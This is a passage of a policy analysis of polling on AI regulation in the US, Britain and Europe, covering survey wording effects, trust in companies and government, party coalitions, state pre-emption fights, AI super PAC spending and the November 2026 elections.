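| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly | 82% | 59% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast | 76% | 54% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down until someone can evaluate safety, keep the current pace, or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down | Not published | Not published |
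| CBS/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 12% stop, 43% slow down | 68% stop or slow down | 41% stop or slow down |
| Pew, 17–23 February | US adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or about right? | 63% too quickly | – | – |
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or about right? | 59% too quickly | 64% | 54% |

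Quinnipiac and CBS asked almost the same question within two weeks of each other, but 77% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop or slow down, compared with 55% of CBS's. That gap is too large for sampling error to explain, and probably comes from the wording. Both of Quinnipiac's cautious answers ended with "until their safety can be evaluated", which gave people a reason for the delay and a point at which it would end, while CBS's wording gave neither. Someone who would reject an open-ended slowdown might accept waiting for a safety check, so the Quinnipiac result is better evidence of support for testing than for slowing down.

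Only a minority in each poll wants to stop AI development altogether, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) concluded that Americans want to slow it instead. The parties also agree less than they first appear to. Most Republicans in the AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast, but only 41% of Republicans in the CBS poll said companies should do anything about it.

People can think AI is moving too fast without opposing it. In an online survey of 6,594 people in March by Blue Rose Research (2026), 57% thought AI was moving too fast, yet 44% were optimistic about its future and 41% pessimistic. Many people also have no firm view. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026), 55% thought slowing development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, leaving about a third who were unsure or did not answer.

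Public opinion of AI seems to be getting worse. In a survey by Bentley University and Gallup, nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier (Semafor, *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*). Attitudes had improved for two years before that, and young adults turned against AI most sharply (Gallup, 2026). More Americans were using chatbots, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the change (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*).

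### More rules, and tests before release

Most Americans worry that the government will regulate AI too little. In an August 2024 Pew survey of 5,410 adults, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. In spring 2025, 97% of the 3,128 adults Gallup surveyed agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. Gallup conducted the survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology.

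The most recent figures on testing come from a poll of 501 likely voters in Iowa and 504 in Ohio, which Inquire, a Republican polling firm, conducted from 19 to 22 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*). In Iowa, 85% supported government safety testing before release, as did 87% in Ohio. All ten proposals in the poll had at least 73% support in both states.

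The question format may partly explain why every proposal wins so easily. Some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, a tendency survey researchers call agreement (or acquiescence) bias. In an experiment from the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked half of their respondents whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions, and about 60% did. They gave the other half the reverse statement, that social conditions were more to blame, and about 57% agreed. The two figures should add up to no more than 100% but came to 117%, so the format alone had produced at least 17 points of agreement.

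AI polls show hints of the same tendency to agree with any statement. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a campaign group's collection of polls, cites a March Ipsos survey in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% agreed that people need to keep up with it. A person can sensibly believe both, but some respondents may have agreed with both out of habit. Pew's question avoids this problem because it made people choose between two opposite worries, and the pro-regulation answer still led by 37 points.

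Even sincere support for testing doesn't show which policy people want. Government testing before release could mean OpenAI's blueprint, under which a developer may ignore a bad result, or the MONITOR Act, under which the regulator can refuse approval. Few voters have considered the difference. People also give opinions on things they know nothing about. When George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans in the late 1970s about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, about a third gave an opinion. An 85% result is good evidence that people want somebody to check dangerous models, but it doesn't reliably measure who they think should have a veto.

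Sponsors can influence results through the questions they choose. Inquire's memo doesn't name who paid for the poll, but it advises candidates to champion "common-sense safety measures", and the poll's main question was about "reasonable" measures, which few people would oppose. Alex Bores, a Democrat whom the AI industry had spent heavily to defeat, commissioned a September poll for a new organisation. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that voters of both parties wanted the American public to decide AI's future rather than Silicon Valley billionaires. An industry group could probably get the opposite result by asking whether engineers or Washington bureaucrats should design new technology.

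The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026) lists the institute's earlier polls on whether federal law should override state AI laws. According to the institute's headlines, Americans wanted safeguards "by a 9-to-1 margin" and rejected pre-emption "3-to-1". Both figures may be accurate for the questions asked, but the first would lead a legislator to expect a ratio of support three times as high as the second would.

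However, sponsorship does not explain the whole pattern. Fox News, which has a conservative audience, and Gallup, whose client worries about losing to China, both found large majorities in favour of caution.

### When safety has a cost

Pollsters can partly correct for easy agreement by stating what safety would cost. Four recent polls did so.

| Poll | What people might give up for safety | Safety first | Speed or lead first |
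|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | Faster development of AI | 80% | 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Keeping the US ahead of other countries | 73% | 23% |
| Inquire, October 2026 | Always being first in the global AI race | 67% in Iowa, 67% in Ohio | 24% in Iowa, 26% in Ohio |

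The race argument therefore persuades about a quarter of the public. It is more persuasive among Republicans, who preferred safety measures by only 50% to 39% in Iowa and 56% to 38% in Ohio. In Gallup's poll, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans and independents would keep the rules even if AI developed more slowly. AP-NORC asked how important several aims were, without making people choose between them. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

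These costs are vague, though. "Not always first" might mean being a month behind now and then, and respondents didn't have to picture a Chinese company holding a lasting lead. Support for safety in the Inquire poll was nearly 20 points lower when the question mentioned the race than when it only proposed testing, but the two questions were about different things. A pollster could measure the effect of a cost better by asking a randomly chosen half of the sample about testing and the other half the same question with a stated cost, such as a six-month wait for new models. Any large difference in support would then be due to the cost.

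A conjoint study makes people choose between packages that differ in several ways, so researchers can work out how much of one thing people would give up for another. In 2022, Pascal König and colleagues ran one with more than 1,000 Germans, using personal AI assistants that varied in price, energy use and how well they explained themselves. People valued an assistant that could explain itself, but a small increase in price cancelled out that benefit, and they hardly cared about energy use. These results may not carry over to laws against severe AI risks, because the study covered consumer products and an opaque assistant is much less frightening than an engineered virus.

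Research on climate policy also suggests that support falls quickly once people have to pay. In a 2018 poll by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute, 57% of Americans said they would pay $1 a month to fight climate change, but only 23% would pay $40. Support for AI safety rules could fall in the same way if the rules raised the price of AI subscriptions.

The supervision now under discussion would inconvenience most voters very little. People who had to wait 30 days for a new model could keep using the old one, and their subscription price would probably not change. Opponents are right that support might not survive large personal sacrifices. That is a good reason to doubt that the public would tolerate the long pause in the Sanders-Casar bill, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would accept a short review.

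### Whether AI moved votes in November

Voters sided against data centres in nearly all the local ballots on them in November 2026, but few people named AI when pollsters asked what had decided their vote. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, as saying AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent". In the September poll for Bores's organisation, AI ranked last of 13 issues that 1,502 registered voters said they cared about. That result is more credible because it was unwelcome to the sponsor.

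Other figures are very different. The title of EPIC's *56% Cite AI in Vote, Yet Big Tech May Win* (2026) puts the share of voters influenced by AI at more than half. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), a report on exit polls, describes data centres as a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue.

Much of the difference probably comes from the form of the question. Cygnal asked what drove people's votes, and a voter who cared most about prices would name prices. A voter asked only about data centres can call them a major factor, and then say the same about prices, health care and immigration. Views on data centres are also a poor proxy for views on supervising frontier models, because many opponents of data centres are worried about electricity bills and water.

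The exit polls do not show that the issue changed anyone's vote either. Most people who opposed a data centre in their area voted for Democrats, but they may have been Democrats already. Most Republicans also opposed one and still voted Republican. To find out whether AI changed votes, researchers would have to interview the same people before and after the campaign, or compare similar districts where candidates did and did not campaign on it.

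For the same reason, voters' predictions about themselves deserve little weight. More than seven in ten respondents in Iowa and Ohio told Inquire they would be more likely to back a Senate candidate who supported AI safety. Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reported that 81% of respondents thought it essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for AI regulation and jobs. Respondents give up nothing by saying so, and they would probably want a clear plan for most other problems too.

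People do have a real preference for supervision of AI, though opponents can fairly say it has been too weak to decide elections. In 2018, before most people had used a chatbot, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe found that 82% of Americans thought AI and robots needed careful management. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Politicians can ignore such a preference for years, but a serious accident could make it urgent within days.

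### Britain, Europe and more optimistic countries

The British are at least as suspicious of the industry. Three in five dislike the big AI companies, according to YouGov polling described in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026). In a survey of about 3,500 people that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in 2025, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. This is closer to a question about a veto than any in the American polls above, although it concerns products in use rather than permission before release.

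In a 2024 Eurobarometer survey, 84% of people in the European Union said that AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. Europeans already have the AI Act, and they have moderate trust in the institutions behind it. In a 25-country Pew survey in early 2025, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

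People outside the West are often more hopeful. Another Pew survey, covering 37 countries and published in September 2026, found that people in high-income countries were more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect AI to cut jobs (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*). According to a summary by the Russian news agency APN, Nigeria was the only country where slightly more people expected AI to create jobs than to destroy them (27% to 26%), while 71% of Americans and 61% of Britons expected losses. Nigeria was also one of the few places where more people were excited than worried.

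So was South Korea, even though 76% of South Koreans expected AI to destroy jobs, the joint highest figure in the survey. People can be enthusiastic about AI and still expect it to do harm, so a legislator can't tell from their optimism whether they would oppose rules. India is a similar case, since 89% of Indians in Pew's 2025 survey trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, more than in any other country surveyed. Only 22% of Greeks did.

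Comparisons between countries also depend on wording. Five days after the Pew results, Gallup published a survey of 37 countries. In 34 of them, more people had positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*), whereas Pew had found more concern than excitement in most countries. Pew asks about AI's growing use in daily life and lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, so its count of excited people leaves out many moderate optimists. The two surveys' results are closer for the West, where *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) also found high levels of worry.

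### Trust in companies and in government

Most Americans do not trust AI companies to supervise themselves. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, only 27% of adults trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

Voters don't trust the government much more. In January 2026, 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in its ability to regulate AI properly, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. That figure has barely changed since 2023, so the doubt predates the present administration. Trump himself also rates poorly, with 67% disapproving of how he has handled AI. A Morning Consult poll of 1,800 registered voters in December 2025, in Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026), found that 36% trusted the administration a great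 deal or a fair amount to regulate AI in a way that protects the public, while 55% trusted it little or not at all. Tech Oversight campaigns against the power of large technology companies, but this question is fairly neutral.

The public does not trust the opposition much more than the governing party on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 23% of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

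Trust also depends on who is in power. In 2025, Pew found that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Democrats are more worried about the pace of AI, so the people who most want oversight currently trust the government least to provide it. These levels of trust would probably reverse under a Democratic president. A licensing law would remain in force under both parties, so each party's voters would sometimes have to trust the other party's officials to administer it.

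Some people who distrust the companies do not support an agency to regulate them. In a 2023 poll cited by Public Citizen, 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves, but only 56% supported a federal agency to regulate AI, so at least 26% distrusted the executives without backing the agency. At least 38% distrusted the executives and backed the agency. Some of these voters presumably thought poorly of the government too, and may have seen an agency as the lesser evil.

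When Gallup asked in 2025 who should test AI systems for safety, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves (people could choose more than one). This fits the private verifiers in the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills better than the government evaluators in the SAFE draft. But most respondents probably did not have in mind experts chosen and paid by the developer, and the Indian experiment with pollution auditors suggests they would be right to object to that arrangement.

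Under either bill, officials would make the final decision, and an outside test can't make anyone trust a regulator who ignores it. A distrustful public has less reason to worry about disclosure rules, because journalists and rival companies can check what a developer publishes. A power to block requires much more trust, though the procedural safeguards that the Fable controls lacked would reduce it. The White House's unpublished framework increases the trust needed, because voters who doubt the government's competence cannot read the rules it is applying.

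## Political coalitions for and against supervision

Both American parties are divided over supervision. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, agreed that unchecked AI was dangerous and that Washington was moving too slowly (Barrett, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*, 2026). Their opponents include Republican leaders in Congress and technology investors who fund candidates of both parties.

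### The Republican split

The investors and deregulators around Trump, of whom David Sacks is the most prominent, think regulation would give China the lead, and they can usually reach the president directly. Sacks had reportedly said at a briefing that he would not oppose the May order on voluntary testing, but he helped talk Trump out of it a few days later, according to Kahn (2026) in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. In Congress, House Speaker Mike Johnson has warned against rules that would "smother American innovation".

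The populists distrust those investors. On 15 May Humans First, a conservative group, sent Trump a letter signed by Bannon and more than 60 others. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the signatories asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models, and called AI executives "unelected elites" who experiment on the public. They are asking for licensing, although they normally want a smaller federal government.

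WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* reported that about three dozen of the signatories were church leaders. Kahn writes that many religious Christians see AI as a kind of "false god", while Bannon has mostly warned about lost jobs. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also lists signatories from the Future of Life Institute, an established safety group concerned about human extinction, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. Six days after receiving the letter, Trump cancelled an order much weaker than the one the signatories had requested.

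Trump has not sided permanently with either faction. His officials held back models in the summer. On 14 September he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", and two weeks later he signed the safety accord with six companies.

Several Republican legislators hold positions between those of Sacks and Bannon, or closer to Bannon's. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have a bill for a federal programme to assess advanced AI systems. In September they pressed for a vote, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas and the Democrat Ted Lieu want AI systems to include a "kill switch" that a person can activate. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes both efforts. Celeste Maloy of Utah is the only Republican sponsor of the SAFE draft. Representative Jay Obernolte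 supports audits and disclosure, but his office also promised "a uniform national standard" that would prevent a patchwork of state rules.

### Three kinds of Democrat

Sanders and Greg Casar want to prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, while Lori Trahan, Adam Schiff and Don Beyer want a regulator that would allow most models.

Other Democrats are closer to the industry. Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia is founding a caucus with a Republican colleague to give small AI businesses more say in federal rules. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado supported a federal freeze on state AI laws in 2025, although he had signed one of the best-known of those laws. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed one AI safety bill and signed a milder one a year later. California's budget depends heavily on taxes from people who work in technology, so its governor has a reason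 for caution about regulation whatever his views on risk.

### Companies and interest groups

AI developers are on both sides. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. OpenAI has moved back and forth. In 2023 it advocated licensing, according to CSIS. Its president, Greg Brockman, later became one of the largest donors to a campaign network that wants light regulation. In September 2026 the company emailed congressional offices urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to a Punchbowl News report cited by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. These positions are more compatible than they seem, because a company can want one federal law mainly to replace many state laws.

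Trade unions tend to worry more about jobs and workplace surveillance than about frontier models. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that they opposed the June draft of the Great American AI Act, even though the draft would have required companies to disclose mass layoffs caused by AI. Construction unions often support data centres because their members build them.

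The table simplifies, since most of these groups disagree internally.

| Group | Federal supervision of frontier models | Federal override of state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks and allied investors | Voluntary at most | For |
| Bannon and Hawley | Compulsory testing; Bannon also wants approval | Against |
| Obernolte | Disclosure and audits | For, on catastrophic risk |
| Sanders and Casar | Ban and pause | Against |
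| Trahan, Schiff and Beyer | A new regulator | Against overriding stronger laws |
| OpenAI | Compulsory evaluation without a veto | For |
| Anthropic | Power to block | Against, unless federal safeguards are adequate |
| Libertarian institutes | Against licensing; some accept testing | Mostly for |
| Safety campaigners | Binding standards | Against |

The third column divides the groups more clearly than the second. People who disagree about what the federal government should require of developers have repeatedly agreed that it should not stop the states from acting.

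### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill by one vote, with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then one of Trump's closest allies, voted for the bill and afterwards said she hadn't known the clause was there. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the freeze on enforcement to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's amendment removing the freeze.

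That vote overstates opposition to the freeze, because Cruz and other supporters voted to remove it once they knew they had lost. But Republican governors, state attorneys general, child safety groups, unions and Bannon had made it too politically damaging to defend.

Republicans tried again to preempt state AI laws in November 2025, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). They considered putting the measure in the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, but could not get enough support. Trump then signed the December order. A president cannot cancel a state law, so he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband money. He also called for a federal law that would leave child safety rules and most state control over data centres alone. Both exceptions suited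 groups that had opposed the freeze.

The June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan combined pre-emption with real duties for developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have overridden state laws for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum explained that the pre-emption clause was aimed at laws specifically regulating the development of models, a description that closely fits the Californian and New York acts.

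House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said it turned the floor set by state laws into "a federal ceiling". ARI ran advertisements against pre-emption in Trahan's home state, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a co-author of *Radical Optionality*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed but still "net-negative" because it would pre-empt state laws. If he is right, supporters of supervision should prefer no federal law to this one, at least while the states are still legislating.

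The sponsors gave way on pre-emption in stages. In July they limited it to the catastrophic risks that the federal bill covered, which won over the consumer group Public Knowledge, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verifiers, also praised the July bill in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. By December none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

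The shift leaves supporters of supervision with less to offer the industry. Most of the industry wants Congress to set a single national rule, which supporters could have offered in exchange for binding federal duties. Under the December bills, developers would have to meet both federal and state duties. Obernolte no longer sponsors the FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says the two are still talking. It is unclear whether pre-emption is why he is no longer a sponsor, but he had made a uniform standard part of his case for the July bill.

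### What the campaign money bought

Most of the AI industry's spending on the 2026 elections came from two networks of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

Leading the Future, a super PAC network launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single national rulebook. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife are also large donors, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. By April 2026, the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

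Public First supports stronger safeguards, and Carson helps to run both it and ARI. Amodei gave Public First $1 million. In February Anthropic gave $20 million to a related non-profit, which opposes freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", according to KERA News (2026). Anthropic stipulated that the money not be spent on elections, but a gift that pays for a group's policy work can free other donors' money for campaigns.

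The networks' policies differ less than their attacks on each other suggest. An article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website notes that both support some guardrails and want to protect children online.

The sums reported in the press vary because they count different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors. Stan reported that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The $250 million figure in White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry. The Next Web (2026) reported that a newer group, Innovation Council Action, had pledged around $100 million against regulation, but this figure does not measure actual spending.

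The networks put $50.7 million into the primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that they spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Stan's figures are slightly higher, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First in support. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept one opponent out of Congress without electing anyone friendlier.

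The strategy behind such spending comes from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PACs spent heavily against a few hostile candidates in 2024 to deter other politicians from opposing the industry. The number of races won is a poor measure of this strategy because its main effect is on politicians who are never targeted. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Fear of the super PACs may have contributed, but Speaker Johnson's opposition would be enough to explain the delay.

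Advertisements funded by AI super PACs rarely state the industry's case plainly to voters. One from Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a Utah candidate who had "fought back against MAGA", while an AI-funded one in Texas praised a "MAGA warrior" (Koltai, 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*). A win for either candidate would therefore be almost no evidence of what voters think of AI regulation.

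### The November elections

According to Sledge's analysis, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen thought the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

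Its largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by crypto or AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

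These losses are weaker evidence of a revolt against AI than they look. Democrats won nearly every close race, and most Republicans supported by either AI network lost, including those backed by Public First. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) put the result at 256 House seats to 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races undecided. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped shape key races, though few voters said AI was the issue that decided their vote.

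Voters sided against data centres in 40 of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted across ten states. The industry's one success was in Harwood, North Dakota, as Capital B reported in November. But the places that held votes were not a random sample, because opponents had usually organised there first, and opposing a data centre does not imply support for testing models.

Opposition to data centres brings the populists and progressives together. Sanders has called for a national moratorium on building them, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, wanted to let local governments refuse them. This opposition also gives AI developers a new reason to negotiate, because they need data centres to run larger models.

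### Brussels and London

In Brussels, businesses have argued more about when rules should start than about whether to have them. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. Legislators later delayed the rules for high-risk uses but not the duties for frontier models. Few European companies train such models, so fewer had a reason to lobby over those duties, although in 2023 France and Germany had tried to spare their own developers from binding rules.

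The EU's AI Act largely prevents the 27 member states from adding their own rules on the matters it covers, so European companies accepted regulation in exchange for a single market. American companies still want Congress to limit state rules in the same way, but legislators have not found terms for a similar bargain.

In Britain the dispute is mostly between ministers and other members of Parliament. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to place binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful models, but successive governments have not introduced a bill. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had supported a campaign for such rules. Unlike backbenchers, ministers have to consider attracting investment from American developers, keeping good relations with Washington, and maintaining the cooperation that the AI Security Institute needs from developers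 to test unreleased models.

### Whether the alliance can pass a law

American populists, progressives and safety campaigners can agree on more than opposition. On 16 September, 20 organisations sent senators a letter published by ARI (2026). They included Public Citizen on the left, the Institute for Family Studies on the right, Consumer Reports and several safety groups. They set three minimum conditions for a federal law:

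- the government, not the companies, must set binding safety standards
- independent evaluation of advanced models must be compulsory
- states must remain free to pass stronger rules

The SAFE draft comes closest to meeting all three. The revised FRONTIER Act fails the first because it has no binding federal standard. But some of these groups will probably accept less than they ask for, since Public Knowledge signed the letter after endorsing the July version of FRONTIER, which also let developers choose their own limits.

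The letter also leaves out the subjects on which its signatories' allies disagree. It does not ask for a ban or licensing, or mention data centres. Neither Humans First nor any large trade union signed it. Sanders wants to stop the race to superintelligence, whereas Trahan wants Americans to win it safely, and no wording on whether a company may begin its next training run can satisfy both. They could still vote together for compulsory testing, incident reports and whistleblower protection, since each would support a future ban as much as future licensing.

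A power to block models is harder to agree on, because each side would sometimes have to trust the other's Commerce Secretary with it. Progressives who watched the administration's treatment of Anthropic may now be unwilling to. Both sides should find it easier to accept a narrow power that depends on a published test, such as the if-then rules Winter and Bullock recommend, than a general licence.

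The new Congress meets in January 2027. If every Democrat votes for a bill, it passes the House easily but needs five Republican votes in the Senate, where most legislation requires 60. Hawley might provide one of them. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. On WilmerHale's figures, Democrats would need about 34 House Republicans, or 24 if they won every undecided seat, and 11 or 12 Republican senators, whereas the SAFE draft has one Republican sponsor.

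Congress has overridden Trump only once, in January 2021, after he vetoed the annual defence bill. Supporters of testing rules could therefore try attaching them to a bill that he would find difficult to refuse. But opponents could use the same bill to pre-empt state AI laws, as they tried to in 2025, and each side can probably keep the other's clause out.

Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, welcomes the threat of a veto because it should push Congress towards light regulation. The bill most likely to get Trump's signature would make the September accord's audits compulsory, perhaps add testing by CAISSI, and override some state laws in return. Many Democrats would refuse to override those laws. They have less reason to compromise now than in June, because pre-emption cannot pass the new Congress without them and the state laws stay in force if nothing passes.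 Sacks and his allies could also accept a stalemate, since it would prevent a licensing law. A stalemate would most obviously hurt developers who want a single national standard and people who think a dangerous model may arrive before the next president takes office.

Democrats will be able to use committees to subpoena documents and question executives under oath without Trump's agreement. WilmerHale expects the committees to ask how companies test models before release and whether CAISI has lost some of its independence. Hearings could give Congress much of the information that a reporting law would provide, but they cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

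An accident might change votes faster than hearings would. Solender points out that the parties now cooperate on large bills mostly after crises, as they did after the pandemic. After an accident, legislators would probably start from whatever text already existed, so the details of the December bills matter even if none can pass now.
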